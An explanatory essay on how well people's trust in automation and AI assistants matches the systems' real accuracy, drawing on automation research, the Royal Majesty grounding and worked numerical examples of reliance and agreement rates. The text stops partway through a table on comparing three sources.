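# Trust calibration when people cannot check what an AI knows

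## What does it mean for trust in a machine to be calibrated?

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and what that system can do. Engineers and psychologists began studying it because operators of autopilots, ships and factory controllers kept making two opposite mistakes. They relied on automation that was failing, and they switched off automation that worked. People who ask an AI system questions can make the same mistakes, often with much less chance of discovering them.

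Suppose a woman finds a letter in Hungarian among her grandmother's papers. She cannot read Hungarian and knows nobody who can, so she photographs the letter and asks an AI assistant to translate it. According to the translation, which is in clear English, her grandmother sold a house to a cousin in 1951. If the Hungarian verb meant "rented out" instead of "sold", nothing in the English would show the mistake. She has to decide how much to believe the translation based only on what she thinks of the assistant.

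### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 paper by Lee and See, two engineers at the University of Iowa, reviewed the research on how people come to depend on machines. It defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help one reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust would hardly be involved if the woman read Hungarian, because there would be little uncertainty, or if she did not care what became of the house, because she would have nothing to lose.

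Reliance is the behaviour of using the machine or following its output. Earlier writers had conflated trust and reliance. Some defined trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, and others as the state of being vulnerable after acting. Lee and See separated them with a scheme from social psychology, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. The woman may believe that AI assistants translate well, because a friend told her so or because an earlier translation read sensibly. Such beliefs shape her attitude, which is her trust. She may then intend to act on the letter, perhaps by writing to the cousin's family, but circumstances may prevent her from doing so.

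Factors other than trust affect each step. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload, perceived risk and self-confidence (the person's estimate of how well they would do without the machine) also affect the decision. A researcher who measures trust by counting how often people follow the machine will therefore attribute to trust some behavior that has other causes. The gap between trust and use is wide in the case of the letter, since the woman may use a translation she barely trusts because she has no other.

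### Misuse and disuse

In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named the two mistakes "misuse" and "disuse". Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring it properly or to make biased decisions. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate the two mistakes with examples from a ship and some paper mills.

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) describes what happened next. After about 52 minutes, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position using only the last known position, speed and heading. The autopilot kept steering by that estimate, so it no longer corrected for wind and current. The only alarm was a one-second chirp in a chart room behind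 the bridge console, and the only lasting sign of the change was two small abbreviations on the receiver's screen.

The ship drifted off course for more than 30 hours, according to the times in the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), though Lee and See say 24. On the second evening, the chief officer picked up a radar target when and where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. He took it for that buoy, but it was probably a different one that marked a shoal. The officer who relieved him never saw the next buoy, but told the master that he had, because he had checked the GPS and the ship was "on track". Lookouts reported red lights, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. At 22:25 the ship ran aground near Nantucket with 1,509 people on board, about 17 miles from where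 its officers believed it to be. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The officers could have checked the GPS against a second navigation receiver on the ship, which used land-based radio stations instead of GPS and was accurate in those waters. The officer on watch at the end testified that he did not do so. The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance among the probable causes, along with poor training and poor design of the bridge equipment. Those last two causes fit what Parasuraman and Riley call automation "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a function without proper regard for how this affects the performance of the people left in charge. Abuse, they point out, can promote both misuse and disuse.

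Lee and See more briefly describe paper mills where some operators rejected the automatic controllers that management had installed, and so lost some of the benefit the controllers might have brought. The case comes from field research that Shoshana Zuboff published in 1988. Lee and See also quote one of her interviewees from process control, who used to judge a boiler by its sound, its smell and the colour of the fire, and who felt uneasy once computers had separated him from those cues. His unease was reasonable, because he had lost the evidence he used to tell how things were going.

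Disuse is harder to study than misuse because a mill that runs somewhat worse than it could have leaves no wreck or accident report. Similarly, someone who throws away a good translation will not find out what they lost.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe good trust along several dimensions, which are easiest to tell apart with numbers. The figures below are invented, and they express trust as the percentage of sentences the user expects the assistant to translate correctly. This simplifies trust, which Lee and See insist is partly a feeling.

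Trust in a machine is calibrated when it matches the machine's capability. Suppose an assistant gets 80 out of 100 sentences right. A user who expects 80 to be right has calibrated trust. A user who expects 95 overtrusts the assistant, which can lead to misuse, or relying on it too much. A user who expects 50 distrusts it, which can lead to disuse, or relying on it too little.

Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose three assistants get 50, 70 and 90 sentences right. A user who trusts them at 68, 70 and 72 has ranked them correctly and judged the middle one exactly right. But a 40-point spread in capability has shrunk to a 4-point spread in trust, so this user will hardly bother to choose the best over the worst. People seem to differ a good deal in resolution. Lee and See cite several studies in which some operators' trust changed substantially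 as the automation got better or worse, while others' barely changed.

Specificity concerns what the trust attaches to. Trust has functional specificity when it varies with the task. Suppose an assistant correctly translates 95% of sentences in printed French and 65% in handwritten Hungarian. A user who sends it equal amounts of both and trusts every translation at 80% is perfectly calibrated on average, but her trust is 15 points too low for the French and 15 points too high for the Hungarian. If she acts on any translation she trusts at 75% or more, she will act on all the Hungarian, where more than a third of the sentences contain errors. If she requires 90%, she will reject all the French, even though 95% of it is correct. A single level of trust that is correct on average can thus lead to misuse on one task or disuse on another, depending on how cautious she is.

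Trust also has temporal specificity, which is the degree to which it follows changes in the machine's reliability from one moment to the next rather than only the long-run average. The assistant might get 85 sentences in 100 right on the clean first page of the letter and 40 in 100 on the water-stained third page. If her trust has high temporal specificity, it drops when she reaches the third page. On the Royal Majesty, the navigator tested the receiver half an hour before departure and found it in perfect order, and the officers kept trusting it as much as that result had justified.

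In 1996 Muir and Moray reported two experiments in which people controlled a simulated plant. When operators came to distrust one function of an automatic component, they also trusted another function of the same component less, but their distrust did not spread to an independent component in the same plant or to other systems. The physical division of the plant gave people a basis for judging its parts separately. An assistant that handles Hungarian, tax law and recipes through one text box offers no such division, so users have to work out for themselves which of its abilities to judge separately, and the answer is not obvious.

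### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into three kinds, which they call its bases.

Performance is what the system does and has done, including how reliable and predictable it is. For the woman with the letter, this would mean earlier translations that turned out to be right. Process is how the system works and whether that suits the situation. She might know something about how such assistants read handwriting and whether old spelling causes them to make mistakes. Purpose is why the designers built the system and whether she is using it as they intended. A tool built for menus and road signs may do badly on a letter from 1951.

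People infer one basis of trust from another. A good record suggests that the mechanism is sound, and a known purpose suggests how the machine is likely to perform. Lee and See report that trust tends to be stable when it rests on several bases and can be volatile when it rests on only one. They also observe that the bases can form in different orders. Someone new to a machine has no record to go by but may have been told what it is for. If so, their trust starts from its purpose and takes account of its performance later.

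Performance has nevertheless received most of the attention, largely because of Muir and Moray's experiments. Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020) traces the idea behind them to earlier work by Bonnie Muir, who in 1987 applied to machines three expectations that the sociologist Bernard Barber had found in trust between people. People expect the natural and moral order to persist. They expect others to be technically competent in their roles, as a patient expects of a surgeon. They also expect others to meet their responsibilities, even when doing so goes against their own interests. Muir and Moray set out to find which of these expectations best accounted for trust in a machine.

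In Muir and Moray's experiments, operators ran a simulated dairy plant and tried to pasteurise as much milk as possible. They could set the pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. The experimenters gave some pumps a constant error and others a random one, did the same to the displays, and had operators rate the pump on a set of scales. Trust depended mainly on how competent operators thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust significantly, even if it didn't affect the plant's output. Operators' trust was also closely related to their use of the automation, and they preferred to work by hand when they distrusted it.

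This result has not held up exactly. Jieun Lee rebuilt the plant and ran it with twelve male students in Japan, three of whom were left out of the analysis because they let the plant crash. Among the other nine, ratings of responsibility predicted trust better than ratings of competence, accounting for 76 per cent of the variance against 62 per cent. The sample was small, and the two ratings correlated so strongly (0.79 over all conditions) that it is hard to say which one influenced trust. The students also left the pump on automatic for about 64 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent for Muir and Moray's operators, so the two groups had rather different experience of the pump.

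The disagreement over which word fits better matters less here because, in both studies, trust rested on behaviour that people could observe. The competence question was whether the pump produced the flow the operator had requested. The responsibility question was whether it did the task it was designed for and kept the volume in the vat steady. A student could answer both questions by watching the screen.

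### Seeing the result

Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a loop. A person relies on the machine, sees how it does, adjusts their trust, and relies on it more or less the next time. They report that a first-order differential equation can account for how trust changes over time, and that the resulting model explained between 60 and 86 per cent of the variance in operators' reliance. The simplest equation of that type is

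dT/dt = (P − T) / τ

where T is trust, P is the performance the person perceives, and τ is a time constant that sets how quickly trust catches up. If trust stands at 80 and performance suddenly falls to 50, trust begins to drop at once and then falls more and more slowly. After one time constant about 37 per cent of the gap remains, which puts trust at 61. A short time constant corresponds to high temporal specificity.

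Even in a plant, operators can stop getting the evidence they need to correct their trust. An operator who distrusts a controller and takes over by hand can no longer see what the controller would have done. Lee and See suggest that this may be one reason why trust doesn't fully recover when the automation improves. High trust creates a similar problem, since Muir and Moray found that the more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. Missing buoys, red lights and discoloured water were signs that the Royal Majesty was off course, but the crew kept trusting its navigation system until the ship ran aground.

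In these cases, operators fail to look at the results or to take in what they see. The account still depends on there being results to see. An operator in a plant or a cockpit can usually see whether the milk is pasteurised or burnt, or whether the aircraft is holding its altitude, so performance (P) has a value and can pull trust (T) toward it. Without a visible result, the equation has no value for P. Trust may still change, but performance can no longer be what changes it. Researchers run experiments that withhold feedback to find out what changes trust in that situation.

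Many answers from an AI system are as easy to check as the dairy plant. Users can run a program to see whether it crashes, or cook a recipe and taste it. They cannot tell whether other answers are right, and this can happen for at least four reasons.

The user may lack the knowledge to check the answer, as the woman with the letter does. A Hungarian speaker could check the translation in a minute, so it is unverifiable for her but not in general. She also cannot tell a small error from a large one. An operator who sees the vat slowly emptying learns roughly how bad the pump is, but a translation with one wrong word looks much the same as one that is wrong throughout to someone who cannot read the original.

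In other cases the user has the knowledge to check, but checking takes too long. A lawyer who asks an assistant to summarise 200 contracts could read all 200, but then the assistant would have saved no time. She can check a few instead, but a small sample provides limited evidence. A system that gets 80 per cent of its summaries right will pass ten random checks without an error about one time in nine. After seeing ten correct summaries, the lawyer may well raise her trust close to 100 per cent on the basis of real evidence of performance.

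Sometimes people do learn the outcome, but late or mixed with the effects of other causes. Someone with back pain follows an exercise plan from an assistant and feels better after a month. Back pain often eases in a month anyway, so the recovery is weak evidence that the plan worked. Pension advice may take thirty years to show results, and by then markets, tax law and the saver's own choices will all have affected them. The assistant that gave the advice will have gone out of service long before, so even a clear result would come too late to correct anyone's trust in it.

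Some questions can never be settled. Suppose the grandmother's letter calls the cousin "our great benefactor", and the woman asks whether this was meant sincerely or as a joke. The writer is dead and left no other papers. Or suppose someone asks whether they would have been happier in the job they turned down. No expert can look up the answer, and waiting does not help. Such questions are a more serious problem for the idea of calibration than the other cases. The translation and the contract summaries have error rates, and so do the exercise plan and the pension advice, given enough patients or savers to study. The user cannot see these rates, but trust can still be too high or too low relative to them. For questions that can never be settled, nobody can measure how often the assistant is right, so there is no rate to compare trust with. For some of them, such as questions of taste or of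 what a person ought to value, people do not even agree on what would make an answer right.

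## How do people choose between their own judgement and the machine's?

The woman with the Hungarian letter had no reading of her own to compare with the translation. Suppose her brother, who took evening classes in Hungarian for two years, reads the same line and thinks the verb means "rented out", where the assistant wrote "sold". To decide which reading to believe, he needs to judge how good his own Hungarian is as well as how much to trust the assistant. He may do well to follow even a mediocre translator if his Hungarian is poor, or to overrule a decent one if it is very good.

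### Trust against self-confidence

Operators of automatic controllers face the same choice. John Lee's doctoral thesis under Neville Moray, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reported four experiments on it. Operators ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers, which they could use or override by hand. Lee introduced transient and continuous faults. He recorded which kind of control the operators used, and had them rate their trust in the automatic controllers and their self-confidence in controlling the plant manually. He and Moray published papers from this line of work in 1992 and 1994.

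In the first experiment, a fault continued to affect trust for several trials. In the second, on the choice of control, Lee fitted a time-series model, which predicts each value from earlier values of the same and related quantities. Trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias together accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of the three controllers. This matches the range that Lee and See gave for reliance, so their range reflects self-confidence and bias as well as trust.

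The third experiment produced the same pattern with different faults. It also showed that the individual biases corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation, so some people leaned towards or away from the machine before they had any evidence from the plant.

Three decades later, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) found the same relationship in quite different tasks. In a simulated warehouse, people used the automation more when their trust was higher and their self-confidence lower. Making the work harder changed neither how much they used it nor their self-confidence. This fits the idea that people compare their trust in the machine with their confidence in themselves, since difficulty would then matter mainly by making them doubt themselves. In a second task, where participants looked for hostile ships, use did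 differ between the easiest and the hardest of four levels. In a third experiment, both perceived workload and changes in the gap between trust and self-confidence influenced use. People may therefore hand over a task because they are busy, regardless of who they think would do it better.

Patton also reviewed earlier studies and found only a loose relationship between trust and dependence on automation. One reason may be that operators who trust a controller equally can differ in how confident they are in their own manual control.

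### A model of switching

*Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) turned the comparison into a computational model based on decision field theory, a psychological theory of how people choose under uncertainty. In that theory, a person's attention shifts between possible outcomes, each of which pushes their preference one way or the other, and they decide once the preference passes a threshold. Gao and Lee extended the theory from single decisions to sequences, because an operator makes many decisions in a row and each one affects what they see next.

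Their operator begins with a belief about what the automation can do. When its performance is visible, the belief moves towards the truth:

B(n) = B(n−1) + [C(n−1) − B(n−1)] / b₁

Here B is the belief, C is the automation's true capability, n is the round number, and b₁ is how poorly the display conveys that capability. If b₁ is 1, the belief reaches C in one round, and if b₁ is 2, it moves halfway to C each round.

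Trust then follows belief with a lag of its own:

T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n−1) + s × B(n) + noise

The number s lies between 0 and 1, and a small s means that trust changes slowly. Self-confidence follows the same pair of equations, with the operator's manual capability in place of the automation's. Subtracting self-confidence from trust gives the operator's preference for automatic control.

Someone on automatic control switches to manual only when this preference falls below −θ, and someone on manual control switches to automatic only when it rises above +θ, where θ is the threshold. Between those values, operators stay in their current mode even if the preference changes sign. Two operators with the same trust and self-confidence can therefore be using different modes, because they started in different ones.

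The following numbers are invented. An operator can run the plant at a capability of 0.7 and knows it. The automation's capability starts at 1.0, and a fault cuts it to 0.4 just after round 0. The example sets b₁ to 2, s to 0.5 and θ to 0.2, and leaves out the noise.

| Round | Belief about the automation | Trust | Trust minus self-confidence | Control in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.30 | automatic |
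| 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | +0.15 | automatic |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.00 | automatic |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.59 | −0.11 | automatic |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.51 | −0.19 | automatic |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.47 | −0.23 | manual |

The automation performs worse than the operator from the moment of the fault, but she leaves it on until round 5. In rounds 3 and 4 she already trusts it less than she trusts herself, but the difference is still too small to reach the threshold at which she turns it off.

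Now suppose that someone repairs the controller as she switches. What happens next depends on whether she can watch it while running the plant by hand. Gao and Lee distinguish automation whose performance is always visible, such as radar that an air traffic controller can observe without acting on it, from automation whose performance shows only during use, such as the sorting function of a photocopier. If the plant's controller is like the radar, she sees the improvement and returns to automatic control in round 10. If it is like the photocopier, she sees nothing, and a different equation governs her belief:

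B(n) = B(n−1) + [B₀ − B(n−1)] / b₀

B₀ is her initial belief, and b₀ sets how slowly she drifts back to it. With b₀ at 50, one of the values Gao and Lee tried, she needs 89 rounds to return to automatic control. She would take just as long if nobody had repaired anything, because her belief no longer responds to the machine.

After simulating both types of automation, Gao and Lee suggested that the type used may partly explain why earlier studies disagreed. In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, trust did not fully recover after the pump improved, whereas other researchers found that people returned to repaired automation immediately.

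An unverifiable answer fits neither kind. The brother can see the assistant's translation whether or not he accepts it, but he cannot tell whether it is right in either case. In the model, his belief would always follow the last equation and depend only on what he thought at the outset. This drift back to first impressions is an assumption that Gao and Lee's data barely tested. Changing b₀ improved the fit by 5 per cent in one of four conditions and not at all in the other three. They expected it to matter more where people could see how automatic or manual control performed only while using it.

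The data came from an earlier experiment with a simulated juice plant by Katrina See, the co-author of *Trust in automation*. Over three days, 24 people completed 38 four-minute trials, during which faults in either the automatic or the manual control grew. Some heard sounds that tracked the state of the plant, and others heard unrelated noise. Gao and Lee simulated 100 operators over 28 of the trials, and the model accounted for 74 to 79 per cent of the variance in how operators divided their time between the two kinds of control. Correlations between simulated trust and the operators' own ratings ranged from 0.73 to 0.90. The correlation for self-confidence was lower in one condition (0.47), largely because of a single participant.

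Gao and Lee chose the model's settings partly by searching for values that fitted these data, and they acknowledged that a good fit is not enough to establish a theory. Their tests of other settings are more informative. In the condition where the model fitted best, at 79 per cent, setting s to 1 (which removes the inertia from trust) still gave 77 per cent. Setting b₁ to 1, so that the simulated operators saw capability perfectly, gave 80 per cent. But the fit fell to 6 per cent with no threshold, and to 4 per cent with a threshold so high that the simulated operators never changed their first decision. The fit depends mostly on the threshold because the real operators tended to spend either all of a trial on automatic control or none of it.

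The simulated operators' use of automation followed an S-shaped curve. In Gao and Lee's fitted formula, an operator whose trust and self-confidence are equal uses automatic control about 61 per cent of the time, which reflects the bias towards automation they had built in. This rises to 88 per cent when trust exceeds self-confidence by 0.3, and falls to 25 per cent when trust is lower by the same amount. The curve is steepest when the two are close, so a small misjudgement of either one can then change what people do.

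### Misjudging oneself and misjudging the aid

Operators in the model learn the true capabilities if the display is good enough. Other researchers have focused more on how people get the comparison wrong. In 2002 Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues studied the "perceived utility" of an automated aid, meaning how useful a person thinks the aid is compared with their own unaided judgement. Nearly 275 students each took part in one of three experiments on a visual detection task. The experiments tested how perceived utility affected use of the aid and compared reliance on automated aids with reliance on people.

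Peter-Paul van Maanen's *Adaptive Support for Human-Computer Teams* (2010) describes the framework behind this work, in which users compare the aid's perceived reliability with their own. Whether they then rely on the aid appropriately depends on whether both perceptions are accurate. Dzindolet and her colleagues suggested that users often expect aids to be nearly perfect, because computers seem unable to miscalculate. The framework also includes motives that have little to do with accuracy, such as saving effort or feeling morally obliged to do one's own work.

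Van Maanen and Kees van Dongen tested reliance by having participants choose between their own answer and an aid's. Participants first read a story about software for naval ships, in which the software and people were both right about 70 per cent of the time. On each trial, they picked one of three options by trying to recognise a pattern. The aid, which had an average accuracy of 70 per cent, then made its own pick, and the participant chose which answer to submit. Afterwards, the screen showed which option was correct.

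Over two rounds of 101 trials, the answers that participants submitted were right 66 per cent of the time. They would have got about 70 per cent by copying the aid on every trial. Van Maanen later had a program make the same choices. It kept a running estimate of how often the participant and the aid were right, and picked whichever had the higher estimate. Suppose the program initially treats every accuracy rate as equally likely, and after 20 trials the aid has been right 14 times and the participant 11 times. Bayes' rule then gives estimates of 15/22 (68 per cent) for the aid and 12/22 (55 per cent) for the participant, so the program picks the aid. The program's choices were right 70 per cent of the time, a modest four points better than the participants, who had seen the same feedback but made worse use of it.

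In a further experiment to find the reasons, 79 people again had an aid and received feedback, and they persistently underestimated its reliability. They were also less inclined to attribute the aid's errors than their own to temporary, uncontrollable causes. This helps to explain the underestimate, because people who excuse their own mistakes as bad luck but treat the aid's as signs of a defect will judge the two records differently even if they are identical.

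Even so, participants in this experiment perceived the aid as 30 per cent more reliable than themselves but did not rely on it more often when the two disagreed. If people simply compared their trust in the aid with their confidence in themselves, a difference that large should usually have led them to choose the aid. Van Maanen found that how much people relied on themselves was also associated with how well they understood their own reasoning relative to the aid's, and with how responsible they felt for being accurate. The brother knows why he read the verb as "rented out", because he remembers the lesson in which he learned it, but the assistant gave him only the word "sold", with no explanation.

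### When to follow the AI

To get as many cases right as possible, a person should follow the AI on a case when it is more likely than they are to be right. If some mistakes do more harm than others, they should instead compare the expected harm of each choice.

The rule still holds when the person and the AI disagree, even though at least one of them must then be wrong. The AI's chance of being right is the chance that both are right plus the chance that only the AI is, and the person's chance splits the same way. Disagreement rules out the cases where both are right, but those cases add the same amount to each total. Whoever was more likely to be right before is therefore still more likely to be right, however much their mistakes overlap. The brother's chance of being right may vary from line to line, though. If he has just studied the verb in this one, he should use his chance of being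 right about that verb, not his average over the whole letter.

A hypothetical test has 50 questions of each of two kinds. On the first kind, a person is right 90 per cent of the time and an AI 70 per cent. On the second, the person is right 55 per cent of the time and the AI 85 per cent.

| Whose answer the person uses | Right on the first 50 | Right on the other 50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always their own | 45 | 27.5 | 72.5 |
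| Always the AI's | 35 | 42.5 | 77.5 |
| Their own on the first 50, the AI's on the rest | 45 | 42.5 | 87.5 |
| The AI's on the first 50, their own on the rest | 35 | 27.5 | 62.5 |

The AI averages 77.5 per cent and the person 72.5. Someone who knew only these averages would follow the AI on every question and get ten fewer right than someone who could tell the two kinds of question apart. Someone who used the AI's answers on the first kind and their own on the second would do worse than if they had ignored the AI. In this example, people can divide the questions correctly if either their trust in the AI or their confidence in themselves varies with the kind of question. A person who rates the AI at 70 per cent on the first kind and 85 on the second, and themselves at 72.5 on both, will use their own answers on the first 50 questions and the AI's on the rest. So will someone who rates themselves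 at 90 on the first kind and 55 on the second, and the AI at 77.5 on both.

The rule also means that overconfidence in one's own judgement can lead to disuse of an AI even when trust in the AI is perfectly calibrated, which the idea of calibrated trust tends to hide. Suppose an AI is right 80 per cent of the time, and a user rates it at exactly 80. She believes that she is right 90 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 60. She will reject the AI's answers and get 60 right out of 100 instead of 80.

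The opposite case is misuse by someone with too little self-confidence. He correctly judges that an AI is right 70 per cent of the time, but he thinks he is right only 60 per cent of the time when the true figure is 85. He therefore follows the AI and gets 15 fewer answers right in every 100 than he would have on his own.

Better information about the AI will not help either user, because both already judge its accuracy correctly. To get the first user to rely on the AI by raising her trust, a designer would have to persuade her that it is right more than 90 per cent of the time, which is false. The only honest remedy is to correct her estimate of her own accuracy. Two errors can also cancel out. A user who rates the same AI at 50 per cent and herself at 40 is badly wrong about both, yet she follows the AI, as she should. Predicting or improving reliance therefore requires knowing about people's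 self-confidence as well as their trust, and in particular how accurately they rate themselves against current AI systems.

### Scoring people's choices

Counting how often people follow an AI's advice is not enough to measure whether they rely on it appropriately. In the example above, a person who follows the AI on exactly 50 questions might get 87.5 right or 62.5, depending on which 50 they choose.

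Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for studies in which participants answer a question, see the AI's advice and then give a final answer. The first is how often participants switch to the correct answer when they were initially wrong and the advice was right. The second is how often they keep their answer when they were initially right and the advice was wrong. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100 per cent on the first measure and 0 on the second, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse. Using both measures separates misuse from disuse, which a single accuracy score would combine.

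Computing these measures requires knowing which answers were correct. An experimenter knows this, but the brother does not, so he cannot score himself. The company that made the assistant cannot score him either if all it has is a log of which translations he accepted.

The measures also reflect luck as well as judgement. Suppose a person applies the rule perfectly to the 100 questions, using her own answer on the first 50 and the AI's on the rest, and that her mistakes and the AI's are independent within each kind of question. On average, she will start out wrong when the AI is right on about 22.6 questions, and will switch on 19.1 of them, or 85 per cent. She will start out right when the AI is wrong on about 17.6, and will keep her answer on 13.5 of them, or 77 per cent. The measures count the remainder as failures, although she made the best choice available each time. To do better, she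 would have needed information about individual questions that showed when the usually more accurate source would be wrong.

Luck can also inflate people's scores. In a test of 20 such questions, the participant may be right and the AI wrong on only four. A participant who settled every disagreement by tossing a coin would have a one in sixteen chance of keeping all four correct answers and getting a perfect score on that measure.

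Guo and colleagues answered this problem in 2024 with a measure of reliance based on statistical decision theory. Benk and Sokol (2026) note in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that it assumes known payoffs, a decision-maker who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, and an optimal benchmark to compare people with. The example shows why a benchmark helps. If people can observe only the kind of question, the best they can average is 87.5 right. The woman who applies the rule meets that benchmark, whichever questions she happens to get wrong. The coin-tosser can expect 75, and a lucky run of four does not change that. If the woman's errors and the AI's are independent, always picking the right answer when either of them had it would give about 95. It would be unfair to hold participants to that figure, because they did not have the information they would need to reach it.

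Benk and Sokol think the framework gives up too much for this precision. In their view, it works only when a decision's options and payoffs are already laid out, and many real decisions are not like that. They describe a hiker in fog, with a storm coming, who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take. The tool recommends the shorter path, and it is right about the length. But the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. A score based on which path is shorter would count the hiker's reliance as appropriate, yet the hiker might have done better to wait for the fog to clear or to turn back.

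Their objection is sound for the hiker, but it does not count against Guo and colleagues' approach when the problem is narrow. An expert could say whether a Hungarian verb means "sold" or "rented out", so an experimenter could collect a few hundred such verbs and compare people's choices with the best they could have made. There is no answer key for whether "our great benefactor" was meant as a joke in the letter, so nobody could work out a score or a benchmark for that question.

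## What can a person infer about an AI's accuracy without an answer key?

The brother has no answer key for his grandmother's letter, but he can count how often the assistant's reading of a line matches his own. If they agree on nearly every verb, he may conclude that the assistant is accurate, and if they often disagree, that it is not. How much he can learn this way depends on how good his Hungarian is and whether he and the assistant tend to get the same lines wrong.

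### Agreement with oneself

Suppose every question has two possible answers, such as "sold" and "rented out". The person is right with probability h and the AI with probability a. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to be wrong on the questions the person gets wrong. They agree when both are right, and also when both are wrong, since there is only one wrong answer to give. The probability that they agree is therefore

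P = ha + (1 − h)(1 − a)

Suppose a person and an AI answer the same yes-or-no questions and make errors independently. If each is right 90 per cent of the time, they are both right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they agree on 82 per cent. If the AI is right only 60 per cent of the time and the person's accuracy stays the same, agreement falls to 58 per cent.

Rearranging the formula shows how agreement changes as the AI improves:

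P = (1 − h) + (2h − 1)a

An AI that is ten percentage points more accurate agrees 8 points more often with someone who is right 90 per cent of the time, but only 2 points more often with someone who is right 60 per cent of the time. If a person is right half the time, a perfect AI agrees with them as often as one that answers at random. People who can only guess therefore cannot use agreement to judge whether an AI is good, even though they have the most to gain from a good one.

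Someone who does only slightly better than guessing can still learn something about an AI's accuracy, but only from a great many questions. The table shows how many questions it takes to tell an AI that is right 60 per cent of the time from one that is right 90 per cent. The figures allow a 5 per cent chance of mistaking the worse AI for the better one and a 20 per cent chance of failing to recognise the better one.

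| How often the person is right | Agreement with the 60% AI | Agreement with the 90% AI | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58% | 82% | 22 |
| 80% | 56% | 74% | about 43 |
| 70% | 54% | 66% | about 103 |
| 60% | 52% | 58% | about 425 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | no number is enough |

In the first row, the person would decide that the AI is the better one if it agreed on at least 17 of the 22 questions. The worse AI would agree that often about one time in twenty, and the better one about four times in five. If the brother is right 60 per cent of the time, he would have to work out 425 verbs on his own to draw the same conclusion, and few people who want a letter translated will do that much work.

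It is easy to find questions on which people are close to guessing. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, wrote 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. Ninety students got 47 per cent of them right on average, and on one question only 19 per cent chose the correct answer. For a typical student on that question, 2h − 1 is negative, so an AI that agrees with the student is more likely to be wrong than one that disagrees. But students who knew which questions they were likely to get wrong would have answered them correctly.

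When questions have more than two options, agreement between a person and an AI is better evidence that both are right. If there are k options and wrong answers are spread evenly among the incorrect ones, two wrong answers match only one time in k − 1. With four options, someone who is right half the time will agree about 3 percentage points more often with an AI that is 10 points more accurate than another. With two options, they would agree with both AIs equally often. Only a person who does no better than picking at random learns nothing from agreement. The advantage of having more options shrinks if one wrong answer is so tempting that most people and most AIs choose it.

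### Putting in a value for oneself

The agreement formula gives the same result if h and a change places. A person who is right 90 per cent of the time agrees with a 60 per cent AI on 58 per cent of questions, and so does a person who is right 60 per cent of the time with a 90 per cent AI. The agreement rate therefore cannot show which of the two is better, although this is exactly what someone needs to know when deciding whose answer to use. To get from the rate to the AI's accuracy, people have to put in a value for their own:

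a = (P − (1 − h)) / (2h − 1)

Without an answer key, people have only their self-confidence to estimate their own accuracy. Suppose a woman is right 60 per cent of the time, the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, and they agree on 58 per cent of questions. If she believes that she is right 90 per cent of the time, she will use the formula to calculate the AI's accuracy as (0.58 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 60 per cent, and mistake an excellent AI for a poor one. More questions will not help her, because they will only confirm the 58 per cent agreement rate.

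The overconfident user in the previous section judged the AI's accuracy correctly, but this woman's overconfidence lowers her trust in the AI. She overrates her own accuracy by 30 points and underrates the AI's by the same amount. An expert who is right 90 per cent of the time but thinks she is right only 60 per cent makes the opposite mistake. She will believe that an AI with 60 per cent accuracy has 90 per cent accuracy, and start following advice that is worse than her own judgement.

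Overconfidence does less harm when people compare AIs with each other. As long as the first woman is better than guessing, the more accurate of two AIs will agree with her more often in the long run, however accurate she believes she is. But she will underestimate the difference in their accuracy. An AI that is right 60 per cent of the time agrees with her on 52 per cent of questions, and she will estimate its accuracy at 52.5 per cent. An AI that is right 90 per cent of the time agrees with her on 58 per cent, and she will estimate its accuracy at 60 per cent.

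A perfect AI would agree with a person exactly as often as the person is right. If an AI agrees with someone more often than that person expects to be right, either the person has underrated themselves or both are making the same mistakes. For example, the brother might have learned a wrong meaning from an old dictionary that the assistant's developers also used as training data, and each such shared error would make the assistant look more accurate.

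### Adding a third source

A second AI can help when h is unknown. Three sources give three agreement rates, one for each pair, and if all the errors are independent, these rates determine all three accuracies. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a general method for estimating several observers' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. For two-option questions, the accuracies can be worked out with short algebra.

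Double each accuracy and subtract one, to get a score that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. Doing the same to the agreement rate of any pair gives the product of their two scores. Suppose the person is right 60 per cent of the time, the first AI 90 per cent and the second AI 80 per cent. Their scores are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6. The person cannot see these, but can see the agreement rates:

| Pair | Agreement rate | Double it and subtract one |
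|---|---|---|
| Person and first AI | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Person and second AI | 0.56 | 0.12 |
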